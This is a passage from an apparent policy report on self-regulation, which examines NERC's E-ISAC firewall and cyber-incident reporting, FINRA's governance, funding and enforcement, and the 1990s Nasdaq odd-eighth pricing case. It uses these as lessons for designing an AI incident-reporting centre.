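The separation is physical as well as legal. Under the 2020 Code, people need a keycard to enter the E-ISAC's operations room, and only E-ISAC staff know the combination of the safe that holds the keys to its sensitive files. At NERC, only E-ISAC staff and designated IT staff have unrestricted access to the portal. Every NERC employee must take training on the Code each year and sign a certificate. The E-ISAC logs all attributed information that leaves the centre, and NERC can dismiss employees who willfully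 break the rules.

NERC polices these rules itself. The team that oversees the Code consists of NERC's chief executive, its general counsel, its director of internal audit, and the two officers in charge of the E-ISAC and grid monitoring. The general counsel investigates any alleged breach. The 2020 Code does not provide for an outside auditor, so utilities have only NERC's assurance that the firewall works.

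### One report, from a utility to its peers

Suppose a utility's security staff notice several failed logins, then a successful one at three in the morning, on the system that outside contractors use for remote maintenance. They do not yet know whether this was an intruder or a tired contractor who kept mistyping the password.

The utility's staff phone the E-ISAC's watch desk. The most useful details are the time, the internet addresses involved, the account and equipment affected, any weakness the intruder seems to have exploited, and whether the utility has called the police. For a less urgent matter, the utility could post on the portal instead and choose whether other members see its name.

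At this point, the E-ISAC's analysts know which utility is calling. NERC's chief executive may see the report with the utility's name on it to oversee the centre, and the general counsel may see it to give legal advice. The utility can agree to let others see it. The Code also lets anyone see it who is authorized under policies that the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has approved, which gives the industry a say in who receives companies' names.

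The analysts then remove the utility's name and location. The officer in charge of the E-ISAC may share this version with one other part of NERC, the Bulk Power System Awareness department, which watches for threats to the grid and has no enforcement duties. NERC's standards staff may not see even this version.

Next, the analysts compare the report with other members' reports, CRISP data and government intelligence, some of it classified. If two other utilities have seen logins from the same addresses, the tired contractor becomes an unlikely explanation. The E-ISAC can publish a bulletin that lists the addresses and advises members to check their contractors' accounts. Members who subscribe to the automated feed can load the addresses directly into their security software. The bulletin does not name the first utility unless that utility has explicitly agreed, and it carries a standard label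 showing how far readers may share it.

Enforcement staff should have learned nothing about the utility's report. But if the utility had failed to protect contractor logins as NERC's standards require, its regional body could still discover this in a routine audit and penalize it. The firewall stops the report from starting a case, but it doesn't give the utility immunity for what it reported. Pilots who report to the aviation system get more protection than this.

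### The reports that utilities must make

If the intruder had then broken into a control system, the utility would probably have had to file a report as well. NERC's standard CIP-008 requires one for serious cyber incidents, and under the version in force since 2021, that report also goes to the E-ISAC. American utilities must also notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

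| | Voluntary report | CIP-008 report |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Anything suspicious, even if unconfirmed | A compromise or disruption of a covered system, or an attempt to compromise one |
| **First deadline** | None | One hour after the utility determines that a compromise is reportable, or the end of the next day for an attempt |
| **Updates** | As the utility learns more | Within seven days of learning new details |
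| **Recipients** | The E-ISAC | The E-ISAC and, for US utilities, CISA |
| **Access for NERC's standards staff** | Only through anonymized, combined reports | The E-ISAC may share the report itself |
| **Penalty for silence** | None | Possible fine |

The first compulsory notice is short. It covers what the utility knows about the effect on its operations, the method of attack and how far the attacker got. This resembles the two-step reporting that Wei and Heim recommend for AI incidents.

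The one-hour deadline is less strict than it sounds because it starts only when the utility decides that an incident meets the definition. Engineers may spend days looking at strange logs before anyone makes that decision. Only the voluntary channel is designed for this earlier period, when a warning could help other utilities most.

The definition of a reportable incident matters even more than the deadline for reporting it. Before 2021, a utility had to report only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task needed for the grid's reliability. Under that rule, NERC received no reports for 2015 or 2016, although the Department of Energy received reports of four cyber incidents in 2016 through its own form. In 2018, FERC ordered NERC to widen the rule, and NERC extended it to cover attempts.

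The wider rule also has a weakness, because each utility writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. A utility that wants to report less can write narrow criteria and still comply. NERC opened a project in 2022 to change the reporting threshold. By July 2025 its drafting team had agreed on new definitions that refer to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, to align them with NIST's. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) record a unanimous vote to send the text for an informal ballot. A schedule from the regional body Texas RE listed the first formal ballot as closing in September 2026.

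It took about four years to bring a change in the reporting threshold to a first vote, and most of the voters come from the companies that would have to report. If AI developers could vote on the definition of a reportable AI incident, they would have the same opportunity to keep it narrow.

Compulsory reports are not Protected Information, so the Code's tightest limits do not apply to them. However, the 2013 ban covers any possible violation that E-ISAC staff learn of in their work, and its wording makes no exception for compulsory reports. The ban therefore appears to stop the E-ISAC from passing a suspected violation in such a report to enforcement staff, although auditors can ask the utility itself for its incident records.

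### What the rule writers learn

A strict firewall makes it harder for the people who write security standards to learn how attackers get in, which they need to know. FERC raised this problem in its January 2020 order on NERC's performance. It asked how the E-ISAC decided what to share with the rest of NERC, what NERC did with the information, and how NERC judged whether to use it in developing standards. FERC added that it was not asking for any particular company's reports.

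NERC replied in June 2020 that its standards staff could use the E-ISAC's public material, the compulsory CIP-008 reports, and internal reports that combined and anonymized what members had sent in. The internal reports could describe a trend or analyze a particular threat, as long as they did not point to an incident at a specific company. Drafting teams could also consult E-ISAC staff as experts. Standards staff still could not use individual voluntary reports, even with the names removed.

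NERC promised two improvements. Standards staff would meet with the E-ISAC every quarter, and NERC's security experts would review the permitted material for gaps in the standards. If they found one, NERC could consult the industry informally or formally request a new standard.

That is a sensible repair, but it leaves a gap when a single intrusion at one utility reveals a flaw in the standards that nobody had foreseen. Until similar incidents happen elsewhere, the E-ISAC may struggle to describe the flaw without identifying the utility. The utility can give permission, or it can report the event through another NERC program that studies grid failures, but it has little reason to do either if it fears a penalty. An AI centre would face this difficulty far more often. A company can stay anonymous among the many hundreds on the grid, but a description of an incident at a frontier developer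 might identify the company to anyone in the field.

### Does the firewall work?

The industry has long feared penalties, with some reason. In 2014, the Bipartisan Policy Center found that NERC and FERC put most potential violations through an enforcement process, which discouraged utilities from checking their own security more strictly than the standards required. A utility that looked harder found more violations and risked more fines. This evidence concerns internal checks, but a lawyer could easily apply the same reasoning to E-ISAC reports. NERC has since treated minor violations more leniently, which has probably weakened the argument but not removed it.

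The Bipartisan Policy Center's remedy was a new body modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. It would evaluate utilities' cybersecurity, study incidents and share the lessons, while NERC continued to enforce minimum standards. Utilities would fund it through dues. The Center proposed to attract members with protection from lawsuits and better access to insurance. Insurance already works this way for INPO, because the nuclear plants' collective insurer requires membership. The Center admitted that the electricity industry would be much harder to organize than the small group of nuclear operators. Frontier AI looks more like nuclear power than the grid in this respect.

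The most direct criticism of the E-ISAC itself came in June 2023. Interviewees told CSC 2.0 that companies' in-house lawyers "on occasion" advised against sharing certain information with the centre for fear of liability, because it is part of NERC, which answers to FERC. Ron Fabela, chief technology officer of the security firm Xona Systems, told Utility Dive that this worry was common among regulated companies and often hindered open sharing.

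NERC replied that it had a code of conduct and kept the E-ISAC's staff and networks separate from the rest of the organization. "To date, this process has worked effectively and without fail," a spokesperson told Utility Dive. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, also thought the concerns were overblown. He noted that NERC had built a physical wall through its Washington office to separate the E-ISAC from the rest of NERC, but that even this had not reassured the lawyers.

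NERC says no report has leaked to enforcement staff, and neither CSC 2.0 nor Utility Dive cites a case in which one did. Its critics argue that lawyers still advise utilities not to report. A lawyer may well give that advice even if the firewall has never failed, because reporting carries a small chance of a fine and mostly benefits other utilities.

The lawyers also have concerns that a perfect record of keeping reports confidential would not remove. The firewall binds NERC and its regional bodies, but FERC can enforce the standards on its own and is not a party to NERC's Code. The 2020 Code allows NERC to disclose attributed information where the law requires it, on the general counsel's advice. NERC's chief executive, who may see attributed reports, is also in charge of the enforcement staff. A cautious lawyer will therefore consider what NERC could be made to hand over as well as what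 its staff have promised, though none of this means that FERC or the chief executive has misused a report.

In its guidance on whether sharing will trigger enforcement, the E-ISAC stresses that it is separate from NERC's enforcement work and does no compliance reviews, but it does not give a plain "no". It also reminds members that a voluntary report does not replace a compulsory one.

Nobody in this dispute has measured the chilling effect on reporting. CSC 2.0 relied on interviews, and its phrase "on occasion" could mean a few cases a year or a routine habit at certain companies. NERC offered no count of reports in its defence. GridEx attendance shows that utilities want to practise together, but a simulated attack exposes nobody to a fine. The E-ISAC's guide quotes praise from members who answered a 2023 survey, though their satisfaction is weak evidence about what other companies withheld.

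Even a full record of sharing volumes would not settle the matter. Volumes might rise because attacks had become more common or because software was sending reports automatically, while lawyers still blocked the few most important reports. A better test would check how many incidents revealed by audits, compulsory reports or lawsuits the E-ISAC already knew about. Someone independent would have to do the matching, because NERC's enforcement staff could not do it without breaching the firewall.

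Few people seem eager to move the centre out of NERC, though that is the obvious alternative. CSC 2.0 concluded that the E-ISAC would probably lose essential funding and relationships if it moved, and called the problem "an obstacle without an obvious solution". Fabela suggested that CISA could be a natural home, since utilities might worry less there about their reports leading to violations, but he cautioned that federal agencies tend to lag behind the private sector in this field. CSC 2.0 also had doubts about CISA, because it found that the agency was not giving critical industries the leadership most interviewees wanted.

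The water industry shows that independence from an enforcer does not guarantee security. A trade association manages its sharing centre, yet CSC 2.0 ranked water among the weakest industries in cybersecurity. It blamed a shortage of money and poor leadership from the Environmental Protection Agency, whose water office had only a few staff working on cybersecurity. The electricity industry's centre has more funding and closer ties to chief executives, partly because of the connection to NERC that makes lawyers nervous.

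The E-ISAC faces its dilemma partly because it could lose the funding and relationships it has had inside NERC for two decades. The planned AI information-sharing centre has no such history, so its founders can decide where to put it before companies depend on it. They could also write protection for reporters into law, which would bind the supervisor as well as the host.

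## FINRA and the SEC, how brokers are regulated by a body they pay for

FINRA regulates the firms that buy and sell securities for American investors, and those firms pay for most of its work. The SEC supervises FINRA and can rewrite its rules, whereas FERC cannot rewrite NERC's. FINRA also treats incident reports differently than NERC does. It has published no equivalent of NERC's information firewall, and it has put its intelligence and enforcement teams in one department.

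### From the Maloney Act to the 2007 merger

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. It did little about the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded directly with customers and one another. These dealers were scattered across the country and too many for the young SEC to inspect. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939 and never had a serious rival.

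Joining the NASD was voluntary for dealers at first, but its members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms dealing with the public.

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him to show how much the system has changed since. In the late 1960s many brokers could not process the paperwork for a surge in trading, and some collapsed. The exchanges were also defending fixed commissions that kept prices high for customers. In 1975 Congress made far more of the SROs' rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change their rules. Cato considers some of this justified, because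 an SRO can shut a firm out of its market, but warns that closer supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

Large brokers often belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so they had two rulebooks and two sets of examiners. In July 2007 the NASD took over the exchange's regulation of member firms and became FINRA. It paid each NASD member $35,000 as an advance on the savings it expected. Small firms had been able to outvote large ones in board elections because every member had one vote, but under FINRA firms of each size elect their own governors.

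### Eleven public governors, ten from the industry

FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm or an SRO. In September 2024 the board had 23 governors, 12 of them public, so public governors have gone from a narrow majority to exactly half.

The change is small, but it shows how little protects the public governors' majority. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board can have 22 to 25 members, with industry seats fixed at ten. The public governors have a majority only if the board has at least 23 members. The Exchange Act requires only that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities, and have no ties to a broker.

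Firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. According to FINRA, the board appoints all the other governors from a list drawn up by its own nominating committee. Industry governors therefore have a say in choosing the public ones. In August 2026 the chair was Scott Curtis of the brokerage Raymond James, and the other industry governors included executives of J.P. Morgan, Merrill and Robinhood. Several public governors have also worked in the industry. One was chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, and another was chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Two other public governors once ran the SEC division that oversees trading.

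NERC has no current industry executives among its independent trustees, but its industry votes on each standard. At FINRA, the industry holds nearly half the board seats, but member firms don't vote on ordinary rules. A firm that dislikes a proposal can lobby the governors, comment publicly and complain to the SEC.

### Fees, fines and a large reserve

FINRA is a much bigger organization than NERC. It spent $1.7 billion in 2025, and it oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people who work for them. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives these sources of income:

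| Source | 2025 income |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, after rebates | $990.9 million |
| Fees for services such as registration, qualification exams and arbitration | $386.5 million |
| Contract work, including running a national record of trades and monitoring exchanges | $285.6 million |
| Fines | $77.6 million |
| Investment returns | $222.2 million |

FINRA's regulatory fees depend mainly on a firm's trading volume, gross income, and number of staff and branches. FINRA must file any change in fees with the SEC. The SEC examines FINRA's budget but, unlike FERC with NERC's, does not approve it every year.

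FINRA also has about $2.3 billion in reserve, mainly from selling its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. That would cover more than a year of spending, so the industry could not quickly leave it without money by withholding payments. Few new regulators would start with a similar reserve.

In 2025 FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to member firms. The rebates followed strong trading and good investment returns, and a non-profit has reason to return a surplus. That year, buyouts and a reorganization also cut FINRA's staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, which FINRA presents as a gain in efficiency. Its fees were a smaller share of the firms' revenue than at any time in the past 15 years. But the firms also had an interest in paying less for a smaller regulator, and their representatives sat on the board that approved the rebates.

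FINRA tries to remove any financial incentive to fine firms. It assumes no income from fines when it sets its operating budget, and staff pay does not depend on them. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists the four permitted uses of fine money: one-off investments in oversight or compliance, education and training, projects needed to meet new legal, regulatory or audit requirements, and rebuilding depleted reserves. The board or its finance committee must approve the spending.

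This is stricter than putting fines into general revenue, but the separation is incomplete. In 2025 FINRA had $84.9 million of expenses that it could use fines to pay for, but only $74.2 million in fines, excluding illicit profits it made offenders give up. It covered the other $10.7 million from its reserves and operating surplus, so larger fines would have saved it money. Some of the spending also benefits the firms, including $9 million for compliance support such as conferences, training and a help centre.

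### What the SEC can do to a rule

FINRA's board authorizes each proposed rule, usually after asking firms and the public for comments. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for another round of comments. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the Exchange Act and disapprove it otherwise, and generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Certain filings, including many changes to members' fees, take effect immediately, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

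In its April progress report, FINRA (2026) describes a proposal to narrow the rules on brokers' outside jobs. FINRA revised the text after its own consultation, and the SEC then received more than 2,000 comments. The SEC has also approved FINRA's plan to end the $25,000 minimum balance for frequent day traders. Consultation on this scale lets outsiders catch mistakes but would be far too slow for issuing instructions during an incident.

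Under section 19(c) of the Exchange Act, the SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of an SRO such as FINRA through its own rulemaking, without waiting for the SRO to propose a change. An SRO supervised this way therefore cannot protect its members simply by refusing to act.

The SEC's power under section 19(c) has limits. In 1988 the SEC used it to stop exchanges from listing companies that reduced existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the measure down in 1990 because the SEC was using its power over exchanges to regulate how companies govern themselves. The SEC can often avoid section 19(c) by issuing a rule for brokers directly, as it did in 2019 with Regulation Best Interest, which covers advice to ordinary investors. FINRA then adjusted its own rule to fit.

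If FINRA fails to enforce the law, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities, remove its officers or governors, or revoke its registration. Revocation is hardly a practical threat, since the SEC would have to find another way to supervise 3,200 firms. The lesser sanctions are more credible, and the SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself.

### Examinations, penalties and appeals

FINRA rates each firm's risk and uses the rating to decide how often to examine it. It conducted 970 of these examinations in 2025, along with more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It has since moved some lower-risk firms from a four-year to a six-year cycle, while continuing to monitor them between examinations. It now tells firms in which quarter to expect their next one.

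FINRA checks market data as well as what firms show its examiners. It uses computers to search hundreds of billions of market events a day for manipulation across 35 exchanges. A broker who rigs a price leaves a record outside the broker's control, but an AI developer's internal tests leave no record outside the company unless a regulator requires one.

FINRA has no subpoena power, but Rule 8210 requires firms and their staff to hand over documents and testify. FINRA can bar people who refuse. Before bringing charges, its enforcement staff normally invite the firm to argue against them, a step called the Wells process. Most cases end in a settlement.

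A contested case goes to a hearing panel, usually a hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people with industry experience. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has both industry and non-industry members. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh and can reduce or cancel a penalty but not increase it. The last step is normally a federal appeals court.

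An appeal to the SEC has traditionally suspended a fine but not an expulsion, so a firm could lose its business before a government official had considered the case. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process without SEC review, in litigation that is still shaping FINRA's powers.

FINRA uses its heaviest penalties mostly on individuals. In 2025 it barred 187 people and suspended 235, but expelled only one firm and suspended four. It ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions that year, down from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's income from fines still rose by $11.6 million.

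FINRA is also giving accused firms more opportunities to make their case. FINRA's *Enhancing Enforcement* (2026) lists an introductory meeting when a case reaches the enforcement staff, progress reports at least every 90 days, a meeting to discuss the evidence, and 30 days to answer proposed charges. It also lists a larger role for the chief executive in enforcement's internal decisions. This makes one person more clearly responsible, but that person answers to a board with ten industry seats.

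FINRA asked two outsiders, the law professor Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, to review its enforcement program. Their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026), urged FINRA to take the "self" in self-regulation seriously and to consider alternatives to formal charges when these would fix a problem faster. They took no position on whether FINRA should punish more or less. But according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* (2026), some of their proposals, such as a time limit for bringing cases and a forum where firms could challenge Rule 8210 requests, would shift the process considerably in favor of accused firms.

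### The duty to report oneself

Rule 4530 requires firms to report a long list of events to FINRA within 30 days, including written complaints that a broker stole a customer's money, felony charges, regulators' findings of violations, and settlements above a set amount. Firms must also report statistics on written customer complaints every quarter.

Part (b) of the rule also requires a firm to report its own violations, and those of its staff, even if no outsider has noticed them. FINRA's *4530. Reporting Requirements* restricts this duty to more serious cases. A firm must report its own violations only if they have or could have a widespread impact, or if they stem from a major failure of its systems or policies and involve many customers, repeated errors or a lot of money.

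The 30 days begin when the firm has concluded, or "reasonably should have concluded", that a violation occurred. FINRA can therefore argue that a firm that investigated slowly should have reached its conclusion weeks earlier. At least on paper, this stops brokers from gaining time the way a utility can when it postpones its one-hour report to the E-ISAC by investigating slowly. An AI reporting rule could use the same wording, though 30 days would be much too long for reporting a stolen model.

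Even a well-written rule depends on people inside the firm passing on what they know. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* describes brokers who never told their compliance departments about complaints or court judgments because they didn't know they had to. Other firms did not check staff email often enough to catch unreported complaints.

Firms file these reports with the same organization that may punish them. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote in his reply to Eckert and Paredes that most enforcement cases begin as referrals from the organization's risk, examination, surveillance, investigation and intelligence teams. FINRA has started a pilot program to encourage firms to report their own violations, and plans to publish guidance on how firms can earn credit by cooperating and fixing problems.

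### Sharing intelligence without a firewall

In 2025 FINRA launched an incident-sharing program, Cyber and Operational Resilience (CORE), to watch for security flaws at the software and service companies that brokers rely on. FINRA asked firms which suppliers they used so that it can warn the affected firms when a flaw appears. FINRA says it had sent more than 6,000 of these warnings by the end of September 2025.

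At the end of March 2026, FINRA opened the Financial Intelligence Fusion Center (FIFC), a secure portal where firms can report fraud and cyberattacks and receive warnings. On the first day, three firms sent in what appeared to be the same fraudulent email, and FINRA issued an alert within two hours. More than 1,000 firms, nearly a third of the membership, had enrolled by 12 August, according to FINRA's *FIFC Reaches 1,000 Users* (2026). Enrolled firms do not have to share anything, and the enrolment figures don't show how many do.

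Another case shows how closely this work is tied to supervision. A broker repeatedly failed to log in to a trading platform, and around the same time the firm noticed an unusually large order. The firm's compliance chief alerted the FINRA analyst who monitors the firm's risks, and the analyst brought in FINRA's cyber-fraud team. They found that the login page was fake and part of a scheme to manipulate the market. FINRA worked with six other victims, warned the industry and sent the FBI a combined referral. The firm got help quickly because the analyst already knew its business, but the analyst's job is also to judge whether the firm is run properly.

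FINRA's published rules for the FIFC contain no firewall like the one around the E-ISAC. FINRA's reorganization instead brings together examinations, investigations, surveillance, risk and intelligence, and enforcement in a new Regulatory Operations department. FINRA says this allows "deeper intelligence sharing" among them.

In an August podcast from FINRA (2026), its staff said firms ask whether sharing information could count against them in an examination. David Ring, FINRA's senior director for strategic and threat intelligence, replied that FINRA was not collecting the information to start examinations or other regulatory action. He said there were "zero examples" of a firm's information being used against it.

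Ring's assurance deserves some weight, but the center had been open for only four months, and he was describing FINRA's purpose, not a legal limit on its staff. In the questions and answers on its *Financial Intelligence Fusion Center (FIFC)* page, FINRA promises that other firms will not learn who sent a report, but does not say whether examiners or enforcement staff can see the report. It also warns that firms using the portal must still file any required reports. FINRA is considering anonymous submissions, which would protect firms better but make follow-up questions harder.

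Suppose a fraudulent email fools an employee and exposes customers' records. The firm is a victim, but it may also have broken the SEC's rules on protecting customer data. If it sends the details to the FIFC, other firms can block the same attack, but FINRA then holds evidence of a possible violation and asks the firm to trust its intentions. FINRA's model has the advantage of making it easier to connect an attack with a weakness that examiners have already seen, but a firm's lawyer would still have good reason to ask for a written rule on how FINRA may use the details.

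### Brokers who stay in the business

The best-known study of misconduct in the industry relies on records that firms must file with FINRA. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to collect the histories of about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record if, for example, a customer had won or settled a dispute, a regulator had imposed a penalty, or an employer had dismissed the adviser after allegations.

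About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work at another firm in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and they tended to move to firms that employed more people with records. Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents.

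These findings reflect badly on FINRA because it already had the information needed to identify many of the risky advisers. It could have barred more of them, or made it harder for certain firms to hire so many of them. Not every record proves wrongdoing, since a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid legal costs. But the median settlement was about $40,000, which is a lot to pay to settle a weak complaint.

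In FINRA's defense, BrokerCheck lets investors look up an adviser before handing over any money. FINRA has also acted against firms with many offenders. Since 2022, Rule 4111 has allowed it to make a firm with an unusually bad record set aside money or accept other restrictions. The study's data end in 2015, so they cannot show whether that rule has helped.

The study is also limited as evidence of capture because it has no comparison group of similar brokers under a government regulator, which might have let just as many offenders continue. A high rate of recorded misconduct can also mean that a regulator is good at making firms disclose it. If FINRA weakened its reporting rules, recorded misconduct might fall even as customers became worse off.

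### Who checks the supervisor

FINRA defends self-regulation on the general grounds that it draws on the firms' expertise, costs taxpayers nothing and is accountable to both Congress and the SEC. Much of that defence depends on whether the SEC supervises FINRA closely. Since the financial crisis, the law has required the GAO to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA, first in an initial report and then every three years.

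The GAO's first review, in 2012, found that the SEC had conducted "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance and executive pay, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *GAO calls on SEC to beef up Finra oversight*. It also recommended that the SEC encourage FINRA to assess whether its existing rules worked. By 2018 the SEC's examinations covered all ten areas Congress had listed, including governance and funding, according to Mondaq's *GAO Reviews SEC Oversight of FINRA*.

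GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) examined the records of 69 SEC reviews from fiscal years 2018 to 2020. These reviews typically looked at FINRA's policies and procedures, including whether staff followed them. The GAO concluded that the SEC could do more to meet its own goals. In InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, Emily Gordy, a former senior vice president for enforcement at FINRA, said the oversight seemed "a little loose" because it lacked formal, documented processes. But she said the GAO had not found a weakness in FINRA's examinations of brokers.

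The next report, GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024), counted 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programs in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. They covered eight of the ten areas, and the SEC dealt with the other two separately. One of these, former FINRA employees, is an obvious place to look for capture, and the SEC had last inspected it before 2021.

The GAO's reviews make it harder to argue that the SEC ignores FINRA. However, an inspection can confirm that FINRA has a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it without revealing whether FINRA is too gentle with its members. The recent fall in cases does not settle that either, since it may be due to pressure from firms, more firms fixing problems early, or the current administration wanting lighter regulation. If the administration is the reason, FINRA would be following the government's lead, as a supervised SRO is supposed to do.

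A better test would follow the cases that examiners refer to enforcement and compare how often FINRA drops them for large firms, small firms and firms with someone on its board. It would have to account for how serious the cases were and how strong the evidence was. FINRA has the records to attempt this. Eckert and Paredes had unusual access to its staff and procedures, but their assignment did not include analyzing past cases, and they did not do so.

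## The Nasdaq price-fixing case of the 1990s

In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, for failing to police the dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD both owned and regulated. For decades, dealers had followed a pricing convention that made trading more expensive for investors, and the NASD had known of the evidence for it since at least 1990. Two finance professors exposed the pattern in 1994. Government investigators then obtained phone recordings, memos and committee notes, so the case shows in unusual detail how a supervised SRO came to protect its dominant members.

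### Why the spread stayed at a quarter

On Nasdaq, several competing dealers, called market makers, posted prices for each stock on a shared computer system. A dealer's bid is the price at which it will buy a share, its ask is the higher price at which it will sell one, and its spread is the difference. The SEC gives this example in its report on the case:

| Dealer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 |
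| B | $20.25 | $21.00 |
| C | $20.50 | $21.25 |

Each dealer has a spread of 75 cents, but a customer can sell at the highest bid, C's $20.50, and buy at the lowest ask, A's $20.75. The difference, called the inside spread, is 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250.

Most share prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Suppose dealer A is keen to sell and lowers both its prices by an eighth, to $19.875 and $20.625. The inside spread falls to 12.5 cents, and the same two trades cost the customer only $125.

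In most large Nasdaq stocks, dealers quoted almost only in even eighths, which are prices ending in .00, .25, .50 or .75. These prices are at least 25 cents apart, so the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents when all dealers used them. Under this convention, a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more had to quote in even eighths. To use odd eighths, it first had to narrow its spread below 75 cents, which exposed it to more trades it didn't want.

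By custom, dealers filled their small customers' orders at the best price on the screen, even if a rival had posted it. If one dealer cut its ask, its rivals had to sell to their own customers at the lower price too, but the first dealer won few of those customers. Dealers therefore had little to gain from cutting prices and reason to resent rivals who did.

### What the professors noticed

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks using 1991 prices. Odd-eighth quotes were almost absent in 70 of them, including Apple Computer and Lotus Development. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain their absence. When an odd-eighth quote appeared in one of these stocks, it typically vanished in less than two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among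 Brokerage Firms* (1994). Christie and Schultz stressed that they had no conclusive proof of collusion, but said they could find no other plausible explanation. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, called the study "irresponsible" and "slanderous".

The newspaper published its story on 26 May 1994. The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) examined individual dealers' prices for Apple and Microsoft and found that virtually all the dealers changed together.

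The newspaper story may not have been the only cause. Two days before it appeared, the NASD and two traders' associations had met more than 100 dealers' representatives at the offices of Bear Stearns, where an NASD executive urged them to narrow their spreads. The SEC noticed that most of the dealers who then began to use odd eighths first narrowed their own spreads to less than 75 cents, as the pricing convention required.

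Other stocks changed more slowly. Government lawyers tracked 224 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers avoided odd eighths at least 99% of the time in nearly 70% of them before the study became public, but in only about 15% by March 1996. The average inside spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents.

### How dealers kept one another in line

In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice accused 24 firms, including Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, of fixing prices. Investigators had questioned more than 225 people under oath and listened to about 4,500 hours of traders' phone calls, which some firms had recorded for their own purposes and had to hand over.

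Traders testified that the convention was at least 30 years old and that senior colleagues had taught it to them as professional behavior. Nobody could say how it began. The investigators found no sign that the dealers had ever met to agree on it, but they did find that dealers enforced it. When one new trader mistakenly raised a price by an eighth, a trader at another firm phoned to ask why she was quoting in eighths. She then raised it another eighth. Other callers were ruder, and one complained that a trader who used eighths was "embarrassing your firm".

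Some dealers also refused to trade with firms that persisted, or traded with them only as a last resort. This was a serious threat, since a dealer left with more shares than it wants often needs to sell them to other dealers. On one tape, two trading assistants agreed that they would sometimes like to quote an odd eighth but would refrain to keep profits "nice and lofty".

The same dealers behaved differently on Instinet, a private trading system that was closed to small investors and let dealers post prices anonymously. In ten of the busiest stocks, where odd eighths were rare on Nasdaq, the accused firms used them for 40% to 50% of their Instinet quotes. If the dealers had naturally preferred round numbers, they would have avoided odd eighths on Instinet too.

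### Did the quotes prove collusion?

Many economists were at first unconvinced that Nasdaq dealers had colluded. In its *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, the Financial Economists Roundtable (1995) argued that a lasting cartel normally needs few members and high barriers to newcomers. Nasdaq had as many as 60 dealers in its busiest stocks, and any securities firm with the minimum capital could become a dealer by notifying Nasdaq. But the group accepted that Nasdaq's spreads were much wider than those of similar stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, and that differences such as company size and trading volume did not explain the gap.

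Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) offers an explanation that does not require a conspiracy. Under preference trading, brokers send orders to a favored dealer no matter who has posted the best price, so a dealer gains little by improving its own. Kandel and Marx's *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (1997) also finds that competition need not push spreads down to cost when prices move in fixed steps. In its model, however, dealers can coordinate on wider spreads by avoiding odd eighths.

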